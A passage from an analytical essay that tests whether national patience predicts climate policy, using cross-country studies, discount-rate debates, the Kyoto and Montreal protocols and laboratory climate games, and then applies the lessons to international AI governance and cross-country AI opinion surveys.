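Their attempt to isolate the effect of language has a similar weakness. They used crop yields from before 1500 to predict which countries would have a future tense, and then related the predicted grammar to climate policy. This works only if old crop yields affect climate policy only through language. Galor and Özak's results suggest that yields also affect long-term orientation directly, and they may have affected wealth too.

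### Income may be a rival explanation or part of the effect

Controlling for income makes sense if wealth makes people patient and also pays for environmental policy. In that case, patience and policy would correlate even if patience had no effect on policy. But if patience makes countries rich, and that wealth pays for better policy, controlling for income removes part of patience's effect on policy.

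The petrol results show how much this matters. When researchers leave income out, the coefficient on patience becomes

β without income = β with income + (effect of income on policy) × (slope of income on patience)

Rieger and colleagues estimate the coefficient on patience at 0.20 when income is included, and the effect of income at 0.40. In the Global Preferences Survey, patience and log income correlate at about 0.62, which is also the slope when both are in standard deviations. The formula therefore gives 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.62, or about 0.45, which matches their estimate without income. The match is partly luck, since the patience and income measures differ slightly between the two sources, but it suggests that income can account for the whole fall from 0.45 to 0.20.

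If patience and income are linked only because patience makes countries rich, the total effect of patience is 0.45. If wealth makes people patient, or something else causes both, the effect is 0.20 or less. Evidence on where patience comes from suggests that patience and wealth each affect the other, which would put the total effect between these two figures.

If patience affects climate action by making countries richer, that effect may not carry over to AI policy, because wealth helps a country pay for clean energy but may also give it more AI companies to protect. The smaller coefficients estimated with controls are therefore a better guide to what patience itself might do in AI policy.

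Other traits may also matter more than patience. *Mapping the empirical relationship between environmental performance and social preferences* compared 76 countries and found stronger environmental policies where people were more altruistic, more trusting and more willing to return favours, even after controlling for economic and geographic differences. Average altruism and average patience are almost uncorrelated across countries, so a study that measured only patience would miss this effect.

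### From citizens to governments

Even if patient people care more about climate change, their governments may not do what they want. The Global Climate Change Survey offers a way to test this. As part of its World Poll in 2021 and 2022, Gallup asked representative samples in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and whether their government should do more.

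In the average country, 69.9 per cent of people said they would contribute and 88.5 per cent wanted more government action. The share willing to contribute ranged from 30.5 to 92.8 per cent across countries. The question about contributing is hypothetical, but people's answers predict what they give to climate causes when they have real money to donate.

In *Are National Climate Change Mitigation Pledges Shaped by Citizens’ Climate Action Preferences?*, Welsch (2024) compared these answers with the emissions pledges that 123 countries had made under the Paris Agreement by late 2021. He converted each pledge into a percentage cut in emissions per person between 2019 and 2030, counting only unconditional promises. The average pledged cut was 5.8 per cent. Iceland promised 67 per cent, while 48 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, had targets that allowed their emissions per person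 to rise.

For each additional 10 percentage points of citizens willing to contribute, countries pledged a cut that was 4.8 points smaller. This relationship disappeared when Welsch controlled for income per head and average temperature. The coefficient became slightly positive, at 0.095, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.46, so an extra 10 points of willing citizens could go with a pledge anywhere from 2.7 points smaller to 4.6 points larger. Demand for more government action didn't clearly predict pledges either.

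The raw relationship is negative because income and climate have opposite effects on citizens and governments. People in hot, poor countries are more willing to contribute, but their governments promise smaller cuts. Welsch's estimates imply that a country with income per head $30,000 higher and an average temperature 10 degrees lower would promise a cut about 24 points larger, but its share of willing citizens would be about 9 points lower.

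Welsch's explanation is that citizens and governments reason differently. Citizens seem to weigh what they stand to gain or lose. People in hot countries have more to fear from warming, and those in rich countries can adapt to it more easily. Governments seem to follow fairness principles they have accepted in international agreements, under which countries that pollute more or can pay more should do more.

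Other explanations are less generous. Poor countries expect their economies to grow, so a target that allows higher emissions may still require some effort. One per cent of income is also a much larger sum in a rich country than in a poor one. And a government that wants to look ambitious can make a large pledge without planning to keep it.

These results fit the hypothesis poorly. Patient countries tend to be rich, and people in rich countries are less willing to contribute. A study could therefore find that patient countries make larger climate pledges even if their citizens had little to do with those pledges. The pattern resembles the GLOBE survey's finding that people in less patient countries more often wanted their society to plan ahead.

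Public support for climate policy also varies too little between countries to explain why their policies differ. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study of 63 countries, found that average support for a range of climate policies was 72 per cent, with a clear majority in every country.

People's beliefs about the danger may predict climate action better than patience does. Welsch cites an earlier study of 71 countries, which found that countries where more people knew about climate change had made stronger pledges by 2016. But awareness is also higher in richer and better educated countries, so this relationship may have the same problem as the ones for patience.

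Climate pledges that go further than the public wants may cause political discontent. Among European Union members and the United Kingdom, people were less satisfied with democracy where pledges were high compared with citizens' willingness to contribute. Welsch controlled for growth, inflation, unemployment and excess deaths from COVID-19. The result is suggestive at most, because the comparison has only 28 observations and subtracts one percentage from another that measures something different.

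### Why 100 countries are not 100 independent tests

The problem with related languages in Chen's research also applies to countries. Sweden and Denmark have similar institutions and a long common history, so finding patience and strict climate policies in both is weaker evidence for a link than finding them in two unconnected countries.

Governments also copy one another. Vu (2024), in *Barriers to the Cross-Border Diffusion of Climate Change Policies*, found that climate policies spread less easily to countries whose populations are genetically more distant from that of the country leading the world in cutting emissions. Vu uses genetic distance as a rough measure of differences in culture and history. About a fifth of the countries in Welsch's sample also set climate targets together, as members of the European Union.

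Valko and Thompson (2025), in *Cultural Differences and Interdependencies in Climate Change Mitigation Efforts*, studied this problem across 63 countries with several measures of the distance between them. Greater cultural distance was associated with less renewable energy, weaker environmental policies and lower spending on sustainability. People's beliefs about climate change and their sense of themselves as environmentalists also predicted national outcomes, even after Valko and Thompson accounted for connections between countries. This is better evidence than Welsch's for a link between citizens and policy, but it concerns beliefs and identity rather than patience.

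Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few had controlled for connections between countries. In their simulations, most of the usual methods did too little to prevent false positives.

Syropoulos and colleagues had planned to control for geographical and linguistic closeness, but they lacked the computing power. They expected that doing so could only weaken their results. Their estimate for long-term orientation, 0.19 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.34, leaves little room for this. Confidence intervals widen with the square root of the loss of information, so if the 101 countries were worth only 50 independent ones, the interval would be about

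0.19 ± 0.15 × √2

or −0.02 to 0.40, which includes zero. The interval would include zero if the countries were worth fewer than about 63 independent ones. The one coefficient in the first table that survived the controls might therefore not survive this correction.

### What this would predict for AI

If AI policy follows the same pattern, patient countries will usually do more about long-run AI risk, but mostly for reasons other than patience. The effect of patience itself might be small. South and East Asia differs from the group of the United States, Canada and Australia by 0.73 in patience, which is roughly two standard deviations, since country averages in the Global Preferences Survey have a standard deviation of about 0.37. After controls, the coefficients on patience are 0.08 to 0.20. If these applied to AI policy, the more patient group would score 0.16 to 0.40 standard deviations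 higher than equally rich and well-governed countries in the other group.

If policy scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen country from the patient group would have a stricter policy than one from the other group 54 to 61 per cent of the time. This is little better than chance, so it would be almost no use for predicting which of two particular countries, such as the United States and China, has the stricter policy.

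Welsch's results suggest a second prediction, that surveys of citizens will be a poor guide to what governments offer in AI negotiations. Governments may respond more to what other countries expect of them or what their own industries want.

One reason AI could differ from climate change is that governments can calculate each country's past emissions and use them to argue about who should pay. AI risk has no comparable record of responsibility, so the fairness principles that seem to influence climate pledges would be harder to apply. Applying them might also put the responsibility on different countries, since a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most advanced models.

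This concentration also limits what an average across 100 countries can show. Many countries contribute to warming and each cut in emissions helps a little, whereas a single developer could cause a catastrophe with advanced AI. Strict rules in 90 patient countries might therefore achieve very little if the two countries leading in AI had none. What matters most for an AI agreement is whether the leading countries would adopt such rules, and a regression that gives Iceland the same weight as China can't show that.

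In the 63-country study, average belief in climate change was 86 per cent and varied very little between countries. People, including experts, disagree much more about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Different beliefs may therefore explain more of the variation in AI policy than in climate policy.

*The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews research on climate and other long-term environmental policy. It finds that governments persistently struggle to make credible commitments, since they can promise cuts that their successors will have to make. It also describes a shift among researchers from seeing climate policy mainly as a problem of countries relying on others to act to seeing it as a conflict over who gains and who loses.

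The first problem is smaller if dangerous AI is only a few years away, because the leaders who promise restraint may still be in office when they have to deliver it. The second could be worse, because limits on AI would impose large, immediate losses on a few powerful companies and the governments that depend on them. Patience among the wider public would do little to reduce their opposition.

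## Climate negotiations and laboratory games about future losses

One country's emissions cuts achieve little unless other countries make cuts too. Climate negotiators try to get countries to act together, and laboratory games recreate the problem with real money. In both settings, patience seems to matter less than what each side stands to lose, whether it trusts the others and whether the rules bind everyone.

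### Stern, Nordhaus and the price of carbon

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government recommended deep and early cuts in emissions. He set pure time preference at just 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for events that could wipe out humanity. That implies a risk of nearly 10 per cent over a century.

The American economist William Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people demand on their investments. Otherwise, governments might spend money on cutting emissions when investing it elsewhere would have done more for future generations. In 1992 he used a pure time preference of 3 per cent.

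If η is 1 and consumption grows at 1.3 per cent a year, the Ramsey rule gives discount rates of 1.4 per cent for Stern and 4.3 per cent for Nordhaus. Climate damage of 100 dollars that occurs 100 years from now is worth 25 dollars today at Stern's rate and 1.50 dollars at Nordhaus's.

The effect on the social cost of carbon, meaning the damage from one extra tonne of emissions, is smaller because some of the damage comes sooner. In *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2024) put Stern's and Nordhaus's assumptions into the same model and got 49 and 15 dollars per tonne of carbon, respectively. (Prices per tonne of carbon are 3.67 times those per tonne of carbon dioxide.) In Nordhaus's own model, Stern's assumptions raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from 35 to 360 dollars. The gap may be smaller in the first model partly because it assumes that societies become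 less vulnerable to climate change as they get richer.

National culture does not explain this dispute. Americans are more patient than Britons on average, yet the American economist chose the higher rate. A later survey of 181 economists, 93 per cent of them in Europe or North America, also found wide disagreement. Their preferred rates of pure time preference ranged from 0 to 4 per cent, even after excluding the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers.

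### A carbon price for each country

Dong and colleagues also calculated what the social cost of carbon would be if the whole world had the preferences of one country. They used the patience and risk-taking scores of all 76 countries in the Global Preferences Survey. Those scores are not yearly rates, so the researchers matched the 5th and 95th percentiles of countries to the same percentiles of the 181 economists, and drew a straight line between them:

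ρ = 2.46 − 3.60 × patience

η = 1.77 − 2.87 × willingness to take risks

In these formulas ρ is pure time preference in per cent, and neither ρ nor η can fall below zero. Germany's patience score of 0.62 gives a ρ of about 0.2 per cent, and China's ρ of 1.02 per cent corresponds to a patience score of about 0.40. On the same assumptions as before, a randomly chosen American would be more patient than a randomly chosen Chinese person about 62 per cent of the time.

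The table shows the results for nine countries. The discount rates assume growth of 2 per cent a year, for illustration.

| Country | ρ (%) | η | Discount rate (%) | Carbon price ($ per tonne of carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1.74 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 82.6 |
| South Africa | 2.25 | 0.00 | 2.3 | 64.2 |
| United States | 0.00 | 1.44 | 2.9 | 30.0 |
| Sweden | 0.00 | 1.62 | 3.2 | 24.3 |
| United Kingdom | 0.53 | 1.63 | 3.8 | 19.6 |
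| China | 1.02 | 1.83 | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| Japan | 2.07 | 2.79 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| India | 2.85 | 2.56 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Brazil | 3.39 | 2.49 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

The median country's price is about 10 dollars, compared with 24 for the median economist. The middle 90 per cent of countries range from 2 to 60 dollars, a factor of 30. The official American estimate changed by a similar factor, about 27, between Donald Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency.

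Patience does not determine the order in the table. Saudi Arabia and South Africa have the highest prices because their people are unusually willing to take risks, which gives them an η of zero. With the average η of 1.75, Saudi Arabia's discount rate would be 5.2 per cent, higher than China's. When Dong and colleagues sorted the 76 countries into four groups by attitudes to time and risk, the poorest group had the highest average price, at 46 dollars, despite being fairly impatient.

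This treatment of risk makes sense only in a model without uncertainty, where η measures only how quickly extra consumption loses value. If a catastrophe is possible but not certain, people who dislike risk have a reason to pay more to prevent it. The model leaves out uncertainty and tipping points, so its ranking could be badly wrong for a danger like AI.

The calculation also shows how easily a government's discount rate can fail to reflect its citizens' patience. Dong and colleagues collected the social discount rates that economists have recommended for particular countries. In these recommendations, one extra unit of patience lowers ρ by only 0.03 percentage points, compared with 3.60 in their main calculation. Some of the economists had followed convention, and others had used death rates. If every government used the rates this weaker relationship predicts, the carbon price would be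 between 19 and 22 dollars everywhere.

Hofstede's measures of long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance give a price of 149 dollars for China and 15 dollars for the United States, which reverses their order. The public data contain only the combined score, as *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) points out, so it isn't possible to check how much depends on the wording of the patience questions either.

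### What divided governments

The most patient countries were not consistently the keenest on early emissions cuts, as they should have been if patience shaped climate diplomacy. Sweden and Germany were keen, but the United States, Canada and Australia, which make up the most patient region in the Global Preferences Survey, were among the rich countries most resistant to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

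The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and set no targets for developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. Australia stayed out until 2007. Canada joined but announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

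All three countries produce a lot of fossil fuel and have high emissions per person, so cuts were expensive for them. The European Union accepted a larger cut, of 8 per cent, but this was easier to achieve because emissions had already fallen in eastern Germany as old industries closed, and in Britain as power stations switched from coal to gas.

Developing countries objected that targets were unfair and would hold down their incomes. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and India about 3 per cent. Indian negotiators could reasonably argue that their country had done little to cause the problem and still needed cheap energy to escape poverty. American senators worried more about future emissions, which were growing fastest in China and India.

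Alliances between countries also changed much faster than their populations' patience does. After the 2011 climate conference in Durban, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, then director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), said that China no longer spoke for the poor countries, which had joined forces with Europe (PIK, *Durban*, 2011). The more than 190 states at the conference still failed to agree on binding cuts.

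The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute over binding targets by letting each country choose its own. This also allowed President Obama to join without a vote in the Senate, which would probably have rejected it. The United States left under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Money and fossil fuels dominated the more recent conferences. At Baku in 2024, developing countries asked for 1.3 trillion dollars a year, and rich countries agreed to lead in raising 300 billion a year by 2035. CCCA's *The Minimal Compromise of Baku*, a collection of assessments by three climate experts, called the results disappointing. At Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries supported a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia and other producers kept it out of the final decision.

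Saudi Arabia's position is the opposite of what its people's preferences would suggest. It has the second-highest carbon price in Dong and colleagues' calculation, but its income depends on oil and it came last on the index of climate laws and measures. Haiti is among the dozen least patient countries in the survey, yet it belongs to the Alliance of Small Island States, which has campaigned for the strictest temperature limit because its members are exposed to storms and rising seas. Colombia and the Netherlands announced at Belém that they would hold a joint conference on ending the use of fossil fuels, although Colombia is fairly impatient and the Netherlands is the second most patient country in the survey.

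Because these cases were selected, they cannot rule out a modest effect of patience, but they show that economic interests, vulnerability and a change of president can easily outweigh it.

### How patient are the negotiators?

Little direct evidence exists on the patience of treaty negotiators, and the best of it concerns trade. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) compared 92 members of the American policy and business elite, including former members of Congress and senior trade negotiators, with 509 university students. Each participant made 20 choices between 100 dollars within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. The elite group was clearly more patient, which is another reason not to use a national average to estimate negotiators' patience.

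The students also decided how many countries to invite to trade talks. Inviting more countries could bring larger benefits but would make bargaining more complicated. On a scale from 1 to 4, the most patient students' answers averaged 0.32 points higher than those of the least patient. Patience explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in all the students' answers.

Patience had no clear effect on whether people wanted to join a treaty. The stated chance of joining was about 3 percentage points higher for the most patient student than for the least patient (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −3 to 9). Adding an enforcement mechanism raised it by 5 points. Students who were good at anticipating other players' moves in a separate game were 11 points more likely to join, and many of them explained that their own decision could persuade other countries. The results for the elite group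 were in the same direction.

In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues found that American policy and business elites were more likely than ordinary participants to reject low offers, even though rejecting them cost money. This suggests that fairness matters to elites, which may help explain why climate talks so often stall over who should pay. In an experiment at the Paris conference, reported in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, negotiators gave scientific forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. If leaders treat AI forecasts the same way, new evidence of danger may change their positions only slowly.

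Carson and Roth Tran (2009) note that elected politicians may have incentives to use discount rates that are bad for society. Voters may look more impatient than they are. When researchers asked citizens about policies with delayed benefits, people discounted those benefits mainly because they doubted the benefits would arrive. The researchers found little sign that impatience itself mattered.

In *Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations*, Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni (2017) surveyed 656 people involved in international climate policy and found them pessimistic about voluntary pledges. Those most involved in the talks were more optimistic, partly because optimists were more likely to stay.

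### Why the Montreal Protocol succeeded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The governments that negotiated the Kyoto Protocol ten years later represented much the same people, so a difference in national patience cannot explain why the Montreal Protocol worked so much better.

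Costs and benefits explain much more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of how the Montreal and Kyoto protocols would affect the United States. Montreal's estimated benefits were 3,575 billion dollars, mostly from preventing skin cancer, and its estimated cost was 21 billion. Kyoto's estimated benefits were 12 billion, and its estimated cost was 325 billion. Under the Montreal estimates, the United States would have gained 1,373 billion dollars from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so, so it had little incentive to leave the cuts to others.

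The danger also seemed close, because scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. But many of the health benefits were decades away, and the ozone layer there will probably not recover until the 2060s. The benefits were so large that discounting hardly mattered. A benefit 170 times as large as the cost would still exceed the cost if a government discounted the benefit by another 5 per cent a year for a century.

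The treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. This resembles Lehrer and Pauzner's trade over time, in which the less patient side takes more of the benefits early and accepts stricter terms later. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive.

### Games about a shared loss

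In 2008 the German biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published a game that many later experiments have copied. Six students received 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, each student could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a shared climate account. If the account reached 120 euros, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise they faced a known chance of losing it all.

The fair share is 20 euros each, which leaves every player with 20. The table compares this with the average payoff if nobody contributes.

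| Chance of losing everything | Payoff if all pay a fair share | Average payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Half the groups failed even when paying was clearly better for everyone. Each player wanted the others to pay more, and some groups ran out of rounds. Impatience cannot explain the failures, since the whole game took place in one session. The size of the risk made a large difference, which suggests that a government's belief about the chance of an AI catastrophe could matter more than its discount rate.

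In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of delaying the reward. They kept the contributions and the target the same but offered successful groups an extra 45 euros per player. Some groups would receive this money the next day and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit future generations.

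Seven of ten groups reached the target when the reward came the next day, four of eleven when it came after seven weeks, and none of eleven when it went toward planting trees. In *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, an article for Edge, Jacquet reports that the tree-planting group that came closest collected 116 euros.

The gap between one day and seven weeks could easily be due to chance, since a difference that large would occur about one time in five if the delay had no effect. The result for trees is much clearer, but those benefits both came later and went to other people, so the experiment tested generosity as much as patience. A player who paid her fair share in a successful group ended with 65 euros if she received the reward herself and only 20 if it went into trees.

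The players were anonymous and could not punish or reward one another, and Jacquet thinks they would otherwise have cooperated more. She told Scientific American that the game "doesn't map perfectly with international negotiations". In *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), her co-author Jochem Marotzke concluded that climate policy needs to give those who make the effort material benefits soon, for example through exports of clean technology.

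Kölle (2018) examined why people contribute less to a shared fund when its benefits are delayed. Impatience was one cause, but people also expected others to contribute less and became less willing to match what others gave. To restore cooperation, the benefits had to rise by an amount that implied a discount rate of about 50 per cent, much higher than the rate people usually show when deciding alone. Surveys of individual patience may therefore understate how much delay harms cooperation, even in patient countries.

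When Kölle delayed the costs as well as the benefits, contributions did not fall. So countries might find it easier to promise restraint that begins in a few years, although they would have to keep the promise when the costs arrived.

How researchers present the problem can also change people's concern for later generations. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found that players discounted benefits to future generations less after being prompted to think about the legacy they would leave. It is unclear how long such an effect lasts or whether it would influence a government.

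### Voting and known thresholds

Rules can protect the future even when some people are selfish. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five online players a resource of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or less, the resource recovered for the next group. If it took more, later groups got nothing.

When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the resource, mainly because a minority took far too much. In another version, each player proposed an amount to take and everyone received the median proposal. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the resource.

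Suppose that 70 per cent of people would take 10 units and the rest would take 20. If players decide individually, the resource survives only if all five are restrained, and the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. Median voting works better because only three players need to be restrained, which raises the chance to 84 per cent.

The vote works only if it binds everyone. When only three of the five players voted and the other two took what they liked, groups did not preserve the resource. On the same assumptions, the chance of success would be 38 per cent, because both unbound players would have to restrain themselves. Hauser and colleagues also found that binding votes reassured people who were willing to cooperate but feared that others would not.

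Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied a different obstacle, uncertainty about where the danger begins. Ten players each had 20 chips, ten that cost 10 cents each to contribute and ten that cost 1 euro each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost 15 euros. In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200.

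If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and everyone plans to give 15, a player who holds back her five expensive chips gains 4.75 euros but loses 15 euros, so it is in her interest to contribute if she trusts the others. If the threshold is uncertain, each expensive chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to her, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, so she does better by keeping her euro, even though the group as a whole would gain 2 euros from the chip.

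Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, and almost all failed when they did not, even though they could announce targets and pledges first. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds and found that cooperation improved sharply once the range was small enough. With the payoffs above, a selfish player gains from giving another expensive chip only if

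15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1

where W is the width of the range. W can then be at most about 16 chips, so scientists would have to locate the danger quite precisely before self-interest favoured cooperation.

Most of these experiments took place in a single country, so they cannot show whether patient populations cooperate better. Reuben Kline and colleagues (2018) ran a climate game in both the United States and China, but they did so to study how people share the cost of preventing damage when some have grown richer by causing it, not to compare the two countries' patience.

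### Lessons and limits for AI

Some of these results probably apply to AI. Delay and distrust weakened cooperation among people from the same culture, so countries with equal patience could still fail to agree on AI. Rules such as median voting helped, but there is no world government to impose them on the United States and China. The Montreal Protocol suggests a substitute that combines trade restrictions, which make staying outside costly, with money or extra time for countries that find the terms hard to meet.

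Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could cause a catastrophe. Governments could agree on a limit, for instance on the computing power used to train a model, and inspectors could check compliance. But a government that believes the real danger lies well above the limit will still be tempted to exceed it. Research that narrowed the uncertainty about where the danger begins might therefore improve cooperation more than any change in how patient countries are.

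AI is easier to negotiate over than climate change in one respect, because only a few states lead its development. If each state independently had a 70 per cent chance of restraining itself, the chance that all of them did so would be 49 per cent for two states, 17 per cent for five and close to zero for twenty. The CFC industry was also concentrated, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Once DuPont supported limits and had substitutes to sell, governments found it much easier to agree.

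Military rivalry makes agreement on AI harder. In the climate games, no player becomes more powerful because another shows restraint. Trade penalties that were enough to protect the ozone layer may be too weak to deter a government that expects to gain a lasting advantage by cheating on an AI agreement.

AI is also developing much faster than climate treaties usually do. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force after governments adopted it, while the Montreal Protocol took less than sixteen months. If governments adopted an AI treaty in early 2027 and it took as long as Kyoto, it would come into force in 2034, years after many forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers.

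## Opinion surveys on AI across countries

Surveys do not show more worry about AI in patient countries, although one would expect it if those countries gave more weight to long-run AI risk. Americans are patient and very worried, while Swedes are even more patient but, at least among the young, much less worried. Some countries move from one end of the ranking to the other depending on the question. Most pollsters ask about daily life, jobs and trust, and few ask about catastrophe.

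### Worry and excitement

In September 2026, two polling organisations each published a survey of 37 countries, and the results seemed to conflict. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the countries Gallup surveyed. The Pew Research Center found that people in most countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report.

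The two surveys may have covered different countries, but the form of the question matters too. Pew Research Center lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited. In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 42 per cent gave this answer, while 34 per cent were more concerned than excited and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Many people with mixed feelings could reasonably tell another pollster that they feel positive.

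The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 52 per cent agreed that AI products made them nervous, and 59 per cent agreed that the products had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos asked about each statement separately, so one person could be both nervous and excited.

The research firm GlobeScan asked a third kind of question in *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*. It gave people a list of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and asked how serious each one was. It interviewed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025, and published country figures for Generation Z, roughly those born since the late 1990s.

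The table compares GlobeScan's results with Pew's for six countries. Pew's figures are from 2026, except those for India and South Korea, which are from 2025.

| Country | Generation Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) | Adults more concerned than excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 52% |
| India | 40% | 19% |
| Australia | 34% | 53% |
| Canada | 27% | 50% |
| Brazil | 23% | 52% |
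| South Korea | 21% | 16% |

India shares first place in GlobeScan's ranking of countries by worry about AI but comes near the bottom of Pew's. Age explains little of this difference, since Pew finds that older people are usually more concerned. Indians may see serious dangers in AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

Opinions on AI also change much faster than patience does. SSRS, an American polling firm, reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. In India, the share of people who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. In Germany, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. Patience cannot explain these changes, though it might still explain lasting differences between countries.

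### Jobs, misinformation and loss of control

Pollsters have asked about jobs more than about any other danger from AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about employment and economic inequality in the 37 countries Pew surveyed. In Australia and South Korea, 76 per cent of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) puts the United States third, at 71 per cent. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected a gain than a loss, by 27 to 26 per cent.

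Fear for jobs is a poor guide to concern about long-run AI risk. South Koreans were among the most pessimistic about jobs in 2026, but in 2025 only 16 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI. A government whose voters fear unemployment might also develop AI faster, so that the new industries grow at home.

Other common worries also concern daily life. Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research, lists human skills, jobs, privacy and inaccurate information. Rules on labelling or data protection could reduce some of these problems without making a catastrophe less likely.

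The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Slightly more than one in three counted AI among their main worries for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). Loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes control" (GZERO Media, 2026).

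This is good evidence that the fear is not confined to specialists, though it does not show whether it is stronger in patient countries. Respondents in the United States and Canada had the most negative views on balance, but they were asked whether AI would make society better or worse.

Pollsters rarely ask about extinction from AI in large international surveys. When they use a statement like the Center for AI Safety's, that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", people can agree without saying how likely they think extinction is, when it might happen or what they would give up to prevent it.

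### Patience and worry in ten countries

The next table shows GlobeScan's figures alongside both measures of national culture. It is illustrative and does not test the hypothesis, because it covers only ten countries and the AI question does not mention long-run risk.

The patience scores for Sweden, the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom come directly from the Global Preferences Survey. The other six follow from the rates of pure time preference that Dong and colleagues calculated from the same survey. Their formula, rearranged, is

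patience = (2.46 − ρ) / 3.60

For the United Kingdom, this gives 0.54, which matches the published score. The long-term orientation scores come from Hofstede and his co-authors (2010) and use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Country | Patience | Long-term orientation | Generation Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.07 | 53 | 18% |
| United States | 0.81 | 26 | 40% |
| Germany | 0.62 | 83 | 24% |
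| United Kingdom | 0.54 | 51 | 30% |
| China | 0.40 | 87 | 13% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.20 | 36 | 30% |
| Japan | 0.11 | 88 | 12% |
| South Africa | 0.06 | 34 | 39% |
| India | −0.11 | 51 | 40% |
| Brazil | −0.26 | 44 | 23% |

The rank correlation between patience and worry is −0.07. A value of 1 means that two measures put the countries in the same order, −1 means that they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated. With so few countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6.

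The rank correlation between long-term orientation and young people's worry about AI is −0.79. Young people worry less in countries that score higher, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. A correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the countries were independent. But without China and Japan it weakens to −0.58, which is not statistically significant for eight countries. Adding the Netherlands to the original ten changes the correlations only slightly, to −0.19 for patience and −0.81 for long-term orientation.

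The figures on worry are imprecise. GlobeScan interviewed about 970 people per country on average. If a fifth of them belonged to Generation Z, a result of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of six or seven points, which is too large to rank Germany and Brazil reliably. Most of Generation Z were also too young to take part in the Global Preferences Survey in 2012, so its patience scores mostly describe older generations.

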